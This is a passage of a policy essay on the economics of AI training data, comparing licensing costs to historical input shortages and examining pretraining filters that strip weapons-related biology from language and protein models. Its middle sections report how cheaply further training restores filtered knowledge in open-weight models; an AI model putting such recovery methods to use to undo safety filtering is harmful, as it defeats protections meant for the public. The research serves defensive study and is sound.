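China mined 98 percent of the world's rare earths in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent, and in September, during a dispute with Japan over a fishing boat, reports spread that it had stopped shipments. Prices rose by a factor of 10 for some elements and 45 for others, and stayed high for about five years, until China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

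In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025, revised March 2026), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues measured each manufacturing industry's exposure by calculating how much of each rare-earth element it used, including through its suppliers, and giving more weight to elements that are hard to replace. They then used a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them. One Korean firm, for example, patented a position sensor that needs no rare-earth magnet and gave the recent price increase as its reason.

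Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 percent more of these patents after 2010, relative to less exposed industries. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster from 2010 to 2018 than from 2002 to 2009, which adds up to about 3 percent more exports over eight years. Most of the increase came from selling more goods rather than charging higher prices, and productivity in the exposed industries also grew faster. Inside China, where rare earths remained plentiful, Alfaro and colleagues found no comparable effect.

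The industries hit hardest by a shortage can do better than less exposed ones, partly because rare earths and other inputs are complements. Alfaro and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution well below 1 in many industries. A shortage then raises the price by more than it reduces the quantity (as in the first row of the table above), so manufacturers spend more on the scarce input, and inventions that save it become more profitable. If the inventions are good enough, they reduce an exposed industry's costs by more than the higher price raised them.

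That last step needs more than complementarity. In the model of Alfaro and colleagues, exposed industries expand only if inventors respond very strongly. The strength of that response comes partly from a feedback among inventors, which Alfaro and colleagues estimated from the patent data. They suggest that inventors may be competing for the same limited research resources. The evidence that rare-earth patents increased is therefore stronger than the explanation for why exports grew. The export result was also strongest in Japan, and in the United States alone it was too small to distinguish from zero.

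The comparisons are also relative, so an exposed industry could grow faster than its neighbours while both grew more slowly than they would have without the quotas. To estimate the total effect, Alfaro and colleagues had to rely on their model. In it, countries outside China lose considerable income when technology is held fixed, but the losses almost disappear when technology can adjust. In the paper's newest summary, Alfaro and colleagues write that the adjustment offsets the losses. This is the best support in either historical case for the view that higher input costs only redirect effort, but it comes from a model in which technology has had time to adjust.

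### How long redirection takes

People who say that data costs only redirect AI development are in effect assuming that substitutes will soon restore earlier performance, or that nothing important will happen before they do.

The disruption to the cotton industry lasted for years. Patents for the new machines peaked in 1863, but British mills used much less cotton than normal until the American Civil War ended in 1865. Production then recovered almost immediately. The new machines probably helped, since American imports stayed low until about 1870, but the recovery also depended on peace. The blockade redirected the industry, but it also reduced production and put mill workers out of work.

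Early losses are harder to see in the rare-earth case, because Alfaro and colleagues report average growth over several years, and the large losses come only from their model. But manufacturers paid very high prices for about five years, and new mines were slow to open. The redirection was also incomplete. The surge in patents faded once China lifted its quotas, and China still controls about 60 percent of mining and 90 percent of processing. In 2025 it announced a new system of export restrictions, which alarmed manufacturers and governments around the world (Evenett 2026). China agreed to suspend the system that October. Fifteen years after the first shock, manufacturers used rare earths more efficiently but still needed them.

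Energy saving took longer still. Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* reviews research on the oil shocks of the 1970s. US economic output per unit of energy had been stagnant before the shocks, but afterwards it began a long, steady rise. Much of the benefit arrived after energy prices had come back down. Labour-saving technology also seems to have improved more slowly while energy-saving technology improved faster, although Clancy warns that this rests on very few data points. If so, the redirection slowed other work, because engineers working on fuel economy were not available for it.

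Clancy argues that invention needs existing knowledge as well as necessity. Covid vaccines arrived quickly because scientists had been doing the underlying research for decades. American aircraft makers in the Second World War raised their output enormously, largely by adopting production lines and other methods that had already worked elsewhere. The delay for AI may therefore be shorter, because developers were training on synthetic data and problems with checkable answers well before licensing became expensive. They may need only to adapt what they have, as the mills did with their carding machines. If they need completely new methods, the delay would probably be longer, as it was with the gins.

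Expectations matter too, because a developer won't spend heavily on replacing text that it expects to be free again next year. By August 1862, *The Economist* warned that American cotton might be scarcer and more expensive for a long time, perhaps forever, which gave inventors a reason to invest. Developers have a weaker reason while the law is unsettled, but they may still want substitutes in case they lose in court.

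Measuring the delay in AI is complicated because models would have kept improving without any shortage. Suppose a developer's researchers are doubling the value they get from each token every year. The developer then loses three quarters of its text, and the shortage pushes them to triple that value each year instead. The developer needs four times as much value per token to regain its old performance, which takes about 15 months. Catching up with where it would have been without the shortage takes about 41 months, because tripling instead of doubling closes the gap by a factor of only 1.5 a year. If the shortage doesn't make researchers any faster, the developer regains its old performance in two years but never catches up.

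People who want to slow AI should care about the 41 months, while a developer that wants to reassure its investors will probably talk about the 15. The difference also makes the evidence easy to misread. A company might announce that its new model, trained without any disputed books, matches last year's best model. That would show that substitutes work, but not that the data cost had caused no delay.

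### How text differs from cotton and rare earths

The comparison fits AI well in some respects. Like the mills, developers have an alternative that is plentiful but often worse, and much of the work is cleaning it. Programs that filter junk out of web pages do roughly the job that scutchers did for dirty cotton. In AI, as in textiles, one firm's improvement can spread quickly to others.

The shock from licensing may be much smaller, however. The mills lost most of their main raw material, and rare-earth prices rose at least tenfold. If licensing adds only a few percent to the cost of a model, developers will lose much less, but they will also have less reason to invent ways to avoid that cost.

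Training also doesn't use up text. A mill that had spun a bale of cotton needed another bale, whereas a developer can train its next model on the same books as its last one. Website blocks therefore cut off new text but not the text a developer has already collected. Unless a court orders it to delete that archive, an established company can keep using it while looking for substitutes, but a new company has no archive. The adjustment delay could therefore be short for the companies closest to dangerous capabilities and long for everyone else.

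Text also differs from cotton in how low its price can go, because copying it costs almost nothing. A cotton planter had to cover the cost of growing and shipping the crop, but a publisher that has already paid for an article can license it for training at any price above zero. Suppose a developer could replace a newspaper's archive for $20 million, including the value of any lost performance. It won't pay more than that for a licence, and the newspaper is better off accepting $15 million than getting nothing. Good substitutes can therefore keep licence fees down even if developers never use them. Something similar happened with rare earths. In the model of Alfaro and colleagues, new technology reduces foreign demand, which reduces China's ability to profit from export taxes.

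If this is right, a general charge from publishers who want money would slow developers and redirect them only a little, and would mostly move money from one company to another. An owner who refuses to sell at any price is different, because the developer then has to use the substitute, however bad it is.

The biggest difference is that a developer with enough computing power can have a model write training data, such as textbooks, exercises and dialogues, whereas British engineers could not build a machine that made American cotton. Models may write better training text as they improve, so the elasticity of substitution could rise over time. A data shortage that would have severely set developers back in 2020 might only inconvenience them now.

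But the model that generates the new text was itself trained on human text, and it can't supply facts about an event or an experiment that it has no information about. Experiments with models trained on generated text are needed to measure how much this matters, and it probably varies by subject. A developer short of programming exercises can generate more and run the code to check them, so it is better off than the mills were with Indian cotton. New laboratory results can't be generated this way, so a developer that loses access to them is more like a monitor manufacturer without europium.

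## The view that only limits on hazardous data can steer AI

If developers can't generate new laboratory results themselves, whoever controls those results has some control over what models learn. On this basis, people who hold the third view think that copyright covers the wrong material, and that anyone who wants to delay a dangerous capability should restrict the data models learn it from.

### Why ownership is a poor guide to danger

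A general charge applies only to data that someone owns, so it can miss hazardous data completely. Copyright protects a harmless new novel but not the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, which is a fact about nature, and scientists put such sequences in public databases that anyone can download. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that most of the data relevant to such models is in the public domain. This data would still be free even if publishers won every pending lawsuit.

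Even among protected works, a general charge does not target hazardous material. Suppose that one document in a thousand teaches something hazardous, and that licensing costs make a developer drop 20 percent of its documents regardless of subject. The developer keeps 80 percent of both the hazardous documents and the rest. If it instead used a filter that caught 90 percent of the hazardous documents and wrongly removed 2 percent of the others, it would keep 10 percent of the hazardous documents and 98 percent of the rest. The general charge would do better if hazardous papers happened to be mostly in journals that refuse to license, but those journals were not selected for safety reasons.

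Early advocates of leaving dangerous text out of training sets argued that developers would lose little by doing so. Few customers need help exploiting software flaws or working with lethal pathogens, and those with a legitimate need could train a specialised model. The advocates also thought a filter could safely miss some documents, because models had to see many examples to learn anything. That argument weakens as models learn more from each example.

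### Data as a point of control

In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) compare limits on data with the two more popular ways of regulating advanced AI. Governments can restrict computing power, but this limits a resource regardless of what a developer teaches its model. They can also require tests of finished models, but by then the models have already been trained. Rules about data can remove harmful content before training starts.

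Data is much harder to control than chips, however. Training doesn't use it up, and because copies cost almost nothing, an owner can rarely get it back once it is online. A dataset is also easier to hide than a data centre because it fits on a hard drive. Hausenloy and colleagues also worry about synthetic data. A model that never learned a hazardous subject can't easily be used to train another model in it, but a developer outside the rules could generate hazardous training data and share it.

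They propose five main measures:

- People who publish hazardous material would put a unique string of characters in it, called a canary token, and developers would have to search for these strings and exclude the documents.
- Developers would have to filter their training data using criteria from government safety agencies.
- Large developers and data vendors would have to show their datasets to an outside evaluator.
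- Both would have to protect those datasets from theft.
- Vendors would have to check who their customers are, as banks do.

Hausenloy and colleagues would introduce these measures in stages. They would start with canary tokens to find out how much hazardous material ends up in training sets, and make filtering compulsory only if necessary. The tokens take little effort to add, but they work only if a document's author includes one, and anyone who paraphrases the document removes it.

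Copyright disputes make the reporting rule harder to introduce. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, says companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford to filter their data but are "incredibly secretive" about it. She attributes this partly to competition and partly to fear of copyright claims. So a general charge gives developers a reason to hide the information a regulator would need to enforce a targeted restriction. Confidential reports would help, as long as copyright plaintiffs couldn't obtain them.

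### What filtering removes

The best evidence that targeted restrictions can work comes from experiments in which researchers train matching models with and without some kind of data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents related to biological weapons. A simple program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a long list. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of the text in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. Less strict filters sent flagged documents to a small classifier to be checked again. Even using the classifier throughout added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

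O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On the remaining questions, where guessing scores 25 percent, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent and the strictly filtered one 35.4 percent. The filter thus removed about 42 percent of the model's advantage over guessing. In a harder version, in which the model judges each answer separately, the score fell from 36.3 to 24.4 percent, no better than chance. The average score on four general tests fell only from 56.1 to 55.5 percent, and with the gentler filters it rose slightly.

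Anthropic got a similar but smaller result when it filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) replaced the documents they removed, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents. Filtering lowered the score on weapons-related questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, removing a third of the model's advantage over guessing, and caused no significant loss on the general tests. But the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so this is weak evidence about models that know the subject well.

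Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to tell in advance which filter will work. One classifier recognised hazardous documents best in a trial with artificial examples. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that the artificial documents were too different from real ones. A regulator that approved filters on the basis of such trials could end up requiring one that doesn't work.

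Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data, since a few hazardous sentences can appear in an otherwise harmless article. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost little in other subjects, apart from a slight drop in biology. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

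### Biological models trained without viruses

Some of the most worrying models learn from biological sequences and hardly any prose. Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. Developers usually release the weights, so anyone can download and modify the models.

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. This made Evo 2 a convenient test case for *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). But there was no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody could say how much ability the exclusion had removed.

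Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, solved this problem by training protein models in matched sets, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed viral proteins and close relatives, or 4.8 percent of the entries. They compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. Removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation between the largest model's predictions and the measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for other proteins.

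Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 without a filter, but by only 0.071 when the researchers had removed all viral proteins. On other proteins, the filtered models gained almost as much as the unfiltered ones. A restriction like this therefore holds back one ability while the rest keep improving, as the third view requires. The result is less general than it looks, because retroviruses account for most of the loss and the researchers trained each model only once. They also measured how well the models predicted proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert that into a risk of harm.

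*ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for models trained on genetic sequences, reports more mixed results. Models trained on many kinds of virus generally classified viruses better than much larger models that weren't. Yet the largest version of Evo 2 matched or beat some models built for viruses, and another large model did well with no viral sequences in its training data. A likely explanation is that the genomes of other organisms contain remnants of ancient viruses. Classifying a virus is a different task from predicting the effect of a mutation, so these results don't contradict those of Maiwald and colleagues. But they do show that a model can still learn about viruses when everything labelled "virus" has been removed from its training data.

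### How long the effect lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the material that was filtered out. The table shows how much of this training each filter could withstand. A token in the last row is a building block of a protein, so the shares are easier to compare than the totals.

| Data removed | Size of model | Further training needed | Share of original training |
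|---|---|---|---|
| Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Medicine | 1.03 billion parameters | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Medicine, with active suppression | 1.03 billion parameters | 2.1 million tokens | 0.01% |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion parameters | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% |

The first row comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models held out more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened the added safeguards. Many companies adapt open-weight models for innocent purposes and could therefore weaken such safeguards without meaning to.

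The two rows on medicine come from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which repeated the medical experiment. After document filtering alone, the largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a short novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi then tried active suppression, periodically adjusting the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Undoing this took about 20 times as much text, and the advantage over plain filtering grew with model size.

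The short-novel figure probably makes filtering look weaker than it is. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical papers, which it may do partly by learning how such papers are written. Answering medical exam questions requires knowing the facts. Even so, the range in the table is so wide that calling a filter "tamper-resistant" means little without saying how it was tested.

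These amounts are all small in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of restoring their largest protein model at under $80, and estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), which summarizes the protein work, calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable", and notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. The protein results give good reason to doubt that justification when the missing data is freely available.

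O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good data rather than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for hazardous material. The real material would probably take more expertise to collect. If this is right, filtering works only as long as the removed data stays hard to get, and someone other than the developer has to keep it scarce.

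### Tiers of access to biological data

Several biosecurity researchers want limits on the most hazardous biological data. In February 2025, scientists marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers afterwards endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. A companion proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026), sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with higher levels for data that would contribute more to a dangerous capability if a model were trained on it.

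The levels run from 0 to 4 and draw on the safety levels of biological laboratories and on genetic privacy rules, according to an interview on Lawfare. Most data would stay open. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes the restricted part as a narrow band, such as datasets that link a virus's genes to traits like how easily it spreads. The proposal classifies data by the capability a model could learn from it. A list of dangerous pathogens would be easier to apply, but it would restrict harmless facts about well-known viruses and miss revealing measurements of obscure ones.

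The tiers have the best chance of working on data that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can take back sequences that thousands of laboratories have downloaded, but a laboratory that makes new measurements can decide who gets them. Bloomfield and colleagues include separate rules for newly created data. The protein experiments give this idea some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of virus, their model got worse mainly at those families, which suggests that it couldn't infer the missing families from the rest.

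An outbreak would strain the system most. Scientists would urgently need to know how a new virus spreads and whether it evades immunity, and the upper tiers would restrict much of this information. If exceptions took weeks to approve, the rule would delay vaccines when they were needed most. The data tiers therefore need an emergency procedure that can approve exceptions within hours or days.

Other proposals restrict the models instead. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data tiers with a framework, written by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for the security organisation NTI, that would base access to each biological AI tool on how risky the tool is. The two approaches cover each other's gaps, since someone denied a tool might train another, and someone denied the data might find a tool already trained on it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall,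 McQuade and colleagues, treats data governance as one part of prevention, alongside controls on AI tools and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

### Objections to filtering

A model trained on filtered data can still use information that someone gives it later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the relevant passage, the models answered many of the questions they couldn't answer from memory. A safeguard added after training made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both trained further and given the information. The researchers add that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may not be helping much. That argument is reassuring for isolated facts, but less so if the model can combine hundreds of papers that the person couldn't understand.

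Another worry is that these results may not hold for larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale, as did Maiwald and colleagues, but Glarou and Jaggi found that plain document filtering removed about as much medical knowledge from the largest model as from the smallest. None of the models in these three studies had more than 3 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are probably far bigger. Rathi and Radford warn that the gains they found could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. They think filtering would still help, because a model that has to work out dangerous facts would do much of its reasoning in writing, where a monitor could catch it. That argument depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning.

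Some dangerous capabilities don't depend on facts that can be separated from the rest of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and note that it has been much less successful against general tendencies such as abusive language. Skill at attacking computer systems may also be hard to filter out, because much of it comes from being good at programming. The third view is therefore strongest for biology and may offer little help elsewhere.

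Filtering can also hinder protective work. A model that can't predict mutations in viruses is less useful both to someone planning an attack and to someone designing a vaccine. Filters remove data by subject, so they can't separate two people working on the same one. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, without training the second from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users connect a filtered model to a restricted database. In either case, the restriction favours defence only if someone can reliably tell defenders from attackers, which requires checking people and has little to do with training.

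Political critics ask who decides what counts as hazardous. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the technique for removing weapons knowledge also works on unwelcome historical events or political opinions. A government that filters a public dataset can influence every model trained on it without the developers knowing. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that people disagree about what is harmful, and they propose making the decisions visible through reporting and public oversight. This would work better in a democracy than under a government that already censors the press. A short public list of restricted types of data would be easier to oversee than a general power to remove harmful text.

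### Could a price do the same job?

In principle, somebody could charge more for hazardous data. Hausenloy and colleagues come closest to suggesting this when they list paywalls, along with licences and background checks, among the ways to restrict dangerous datasets. Economists often recommend such a charge for pollution, so that the polluter pays for the damage each extra tonne does and stops adding more when the charge exceeds the benefit.

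Charging a fee is a poor way to control hazardous data because it keeps out people who can't pay, and they aren't necessarily the people who would do harm. Suppose a regulator charges $100,000 for a dataset. A leading AI company could easily pay, and so could a well-funded attacker, but a university team working on vaccines might have to give up. A background check would serve the team better and stop at least some attackers.

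Putting a price on hazardous data is harder because data can be copied. A factory that pays to emit one tonne of smoke has to pay again for the next, but if one buyer leaks a dataset, everyone else can get it for free. The regulator would also have to estimate the damage in advance, and a single misuse could be enormously damaging. When slightly too much of something could cause a catastrophe, a firm limit is usually safer than a price, because a price set slightly too low can let the catastrophe happen.

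Data owners are poorly suited to set such a price. A journal publisher earns more by selling to more developers and doesn't pay for the harm if one of them misuses the material. Much of the most relevant biological data has no owner who could charge for it. A government agency would be better suited, and could base its fees on something like the Biosecurity Data Levels. But once the agency has sorted the data by danger and checked the buyers, it has done most of what a targeted restriction requires, and the fee adds little except money to pay for the checks.

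Prices look more useful for encouraging protective data. Hausenloy and colleagues want data producers to create more beneficial data and developers to give it more weight in training. A government could subsidise datasets that mainly help defenders, such as records of repaired software flaws or measurements of how well air filters remove viruses. Leaks of this data would do little harm, and the government wouldn't need to know who the attackers were.

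## How large the data bill is beside the cost of computing

A price on data can change a developer's plans only if it is large compared with the developer's other spending, especially on computing. Any comparison is rough because the amount of text a fee covers is usually not public, even when the fee is.

### What developers have paid

Google pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, and Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years, about the same annual rate as OpenAI's earlier deal with the company. Scientific publishers have accepted less. Taylor & Francis licensed journals and textbooks to Microsoft for about $10 million, and Wiley reported $23 million from Anthropic, Amazon's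 cloud division and the search company Perplexity.

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public deals for text, images and other data. Only 16 had a public price, and those totaled $677.3 million. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, puts deals with news publishers, scientific publishers and authors at $300 million or more by September 2025. Both totals are minimums because they exclude undisclosed fees. Even so, Anthropic's settlement in the Bartz case cost more than twice the larger total.

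Some of this money pays for uses other than training, so the full fees overstate the price of training data. Amazon's contract with the Times also lets Alexa summarise articles, and Davies links Meta's deals to its assistant Muse, whose users ask about local news, sports and politics. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, finds that training is becoming less prominent in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

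Publishers also compete with data brokers who resell their work. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, gives an estimate of $1 billion for the brokers' business in scraped content, and very little of that money reaches newsrooms. A developer that can buy copies from a broker has less reason to accept a publisher's terms.

### The price of a million tokens

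Dollars per million tokens is a common unit for the costs of text and computing. A 75,000-word book is about 100,000 tokens. For news archives, the table assumes 10 million articles of 1,000 tokens each.

| Text | Price | Amount of text | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's writing | $100 an hour (assumed) | 670 tokens an hour (assumed) | 150,000 |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 a title | 100,000 tokens | 50,000 |
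| Bartz settlement | $3,000 a book | 100,000 tokens | 30,000 |
| News archive, one year | $25 million | 10 billion tokens (assumed) | 2,500 |
| Reddit, one year | $60 million | Under 15 trillion tokens | Over 4 |

The Reddit figure is a lower limit because Reddit holds only part of the text on the public internet, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas estimate at around 15 trillion tokens. If Reddit supplied 1 percent of that amount, Google would be paying $400 per million tokens.

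Specialists cost the most per token, but developers buy little of their work. Mercor's annualized revenue of $450 million would pay for only 3 billion tokens at the rate in the table, even if the company kept nothing for itself.

Computing costs much less per token than books do. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If a developer rents chips for $2.40 an hour and gets 400 trillion useful operations a second from each, the computing to train a model with 100 billion parameters costs about $1 per million tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters, it costs about $10. Chip prices vary, but they would have to be thousands of times higher to change the comparison.

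### Adding a price to the scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind published the scaling law that most later work starts from:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited text.

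Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.339 and b at 0.285. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, corrected these to 0.348 and 0.366. Under the corrected law, doubling the text cuts the third term by 22 percent instead of 18. *Skaling* (2026) offers a formula that fits the evidence better by changing how the second and third terms combine. It predicts different errors, but the best balance between model size and text is the same as under the 2022 formula, even when text has a price, because whatever minimizes the sum of the two terms also minimizes the error.

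Let p be the price of one operation and q the price of one token. If the developer reads each token once, training costs

cost = 6pND + qD

Now suppose the developer makes the model 1 percent larger. The error falls by about 1 percent of aA/N^a, and the computing bill, 6pND, rises by 1 percent. If the developer instead buys 1 percent more text, the error falls by about 1 percent of bB/D^b, but both the computing bill and the data bill rise by 1 percent. The developer has found the best mix when a dollar removes the same amount of error either way:

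(aA/N^a) / (6pND) = (bB/D^b) / (6pND + qD)

Rearranging gives

(bB/D^b) / (aA/N^a) = 1 + q/(6pN)

The last term, q/(6pN), is the price of a token divided by the cost of the computing the model does on it. The right-hand side is 1 when text is free and 2 when a token costs as much as the computing. In the second case, the developer should stop buying text when limited text still causes twice as much error as limited model size, with each error weighted by its exponent.

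N is in the denominator, so a given price per token adds more, relative to the cost of computing, for developers of small models than for developers of large ones. Text at $10 per million tokens costs ten times as much as the computing for a model with 100 billion parameters, and the same as the computing for one with a trillion.

### A book and a bulk licence

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and, if text were free, would train a model of 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. If computing for that model costs $1 per million tokens, the budget is $2 million. Let r be the price of text per token divided by that model's computing cost per token, and let n be the size of the model the developer trains when it must pay for text, divided by the size of the original model. The condition above then becomes n^(1+a) = (n + r)^(1−b), and the developer trains on 1/(n + r) times as many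 tokens as before. The corrected exponents give the following results.

| Price per million tokens | Model size (free text = 1) | Tokens (free text = 1) | Share of budget spent on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| $0.10 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 8% |
| $1 | 1.55 | 0.39 | 39% |
| $4 | 2.39 | 0.16 | 63% |
| $30,000 | 128 | 0.00003 | 99.6% |

A bulk licence at 10 cents per million tokens hardly matters. The developer buys 15 percent less text and makes the model 8 percent larger. It would have to spend about 10 percent more to reach its original level of error. If the cost of reaching a given level halves every year, a developer that can't spend more is set back about seven weeks.

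At $1 per million tokens, reaching the original error costs 72 percent more, and the delay is about nine months. That would be a serious setback only for a developer that had to pay this price for all its text and had no cheaper substitute.

At the price of the Bartz books, the formula gives the absurd result that the developer should train a model of nearly 13 trillion parameters on about 660 books. The 2022 scaling law does not account for a model memorising a small set of books instead of learning from it, so a larger model always looks better.

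Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, add such a term. They also let the developer train on the same text several times, paying for the computing each time but for the text only once. As text gets more expensive, the best choice under their formula shifts towards a smaller model, fewer distinct tokens and more passes through them. In one example, a developer with free text trains a model of 5.2 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens. In their "licensed corpora" case, the developer trains a model of 1.2 billion parameters with 80 passes through 6.3 billion tokens, and the error rises from 2.14 to 2.30.

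The label is misleading because Bryant and Liu define the case by the ratio between the price of a token and the price of an operation. At the computing price assumed above, that ratio puts text at less than $2 per million tokens, about one eighteen-thousandth of the price of the Bartz books. They also chose the strength of the memorising effect for illustration, so the exact numbers mean little. The two formulas differ on the size of the model, but in both a developer buys much less text long before the price approaches that of a book.

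The same condition also gives the most that a developer should pay for text. If a developer is so short of text that the left-hand side equals 3, another token is worth twice the cost of the computing on it, which is $2 per million tokens for a model with 100 billion parameters. A price in the thousands of dollars makes sense only for text that improves the model far more than an average page does, or that the developer wants for another purpose, such as answering questions about today's news.

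### From the price of a token to the whole bill

Few tokens would ever cost $30,000 per million, which is roughly what the Bartz settlement works out to. That settlement was not a licence, and the 482,000 books it covered contain roughly 48 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the 15 trillion on the public internet. If a developer paid $1.5 billion for those books and got 15 trillion other tokens free, its text would cost about $100 per million tokens on average.

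Developers also use text more than once. If a developer trains ten models, each with a trillion parameters, on the same book, the computing for all ten costs $100 per million tokens of the book's text. The book then costs 300 times as much as the computing, instead of 30,000 times.

Many contracts don't charge by the token. Davies reports that an executive at the magazine publisher People Inc. described its agreement with Meta as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". A flat fee affects the decision to sign, but after that q is zero. Another article then costs Meta only the computing, so it has no reason to use less text or build a different model. Bryant and Liu reach the same result for text that a developer already owns, because money already spent doesn't change what the next token is worth.

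The total matters more to a rich developer than the price per token. Training a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $150 million at the assumed chip price. Peukert cites estimates from 2024 that put the cost of training a leading model above tens of millions of dollars. The most expensive runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued, though Peukert doubts that it will. In those estimates, chips make up 47 to 65 percent of the cost and staff most of the rest, and the price of the data isn't included.

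The final training run is only part of a developer's computing, which also includes experiments, failed runs and answering customers' queries. Suppose a leading company spends $10 billion a year on all this computing. Ten licences the size of Meta's deal with News Corp, at $50 million a year each, would add 5 percent. A one-off payment of $1.5 billion for books would add 3 percent a year if the company used them for five years. Costs of this size might make managers bargain harder, but they wouldn't stop the company from training its next model. A start-up with $20 million for computing couldn't afford one such licence.

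### The cost of paying every author

The bill would be much larger if developers had to pay for all the text they use. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to have people write the training sets of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed writers produce 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This comes to about $1,600 per million tokens.

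They meant the estimate to be low. They point out that their own paper would have taken about two hours to write at 30 words a minute, but it "took considerably longer". Their method values the text of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, while the publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing.

Even so, the text cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model they studied. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4. It was about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that cost unusually little to train, which is well above the range of 10 to 1,000 given in their summary. For eight of the ten organisations they compared, the text cost more than a tenth of yearly revenue, and for three of those eight it cost more than the entire year's revenue.

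These numbers measure the labour behind the text, not the price a developer would pay. Most of the writers wrote for other readers before any developer wanted their work, so many would accept much less than the cost of writing it again. Kandpal and Raffel also charge the whole dataset to one model, although developers reuse much of their text. But HarperCollins charges about 30 times their rate for its books. So the estimate is too low for some text and far too high for the rest.

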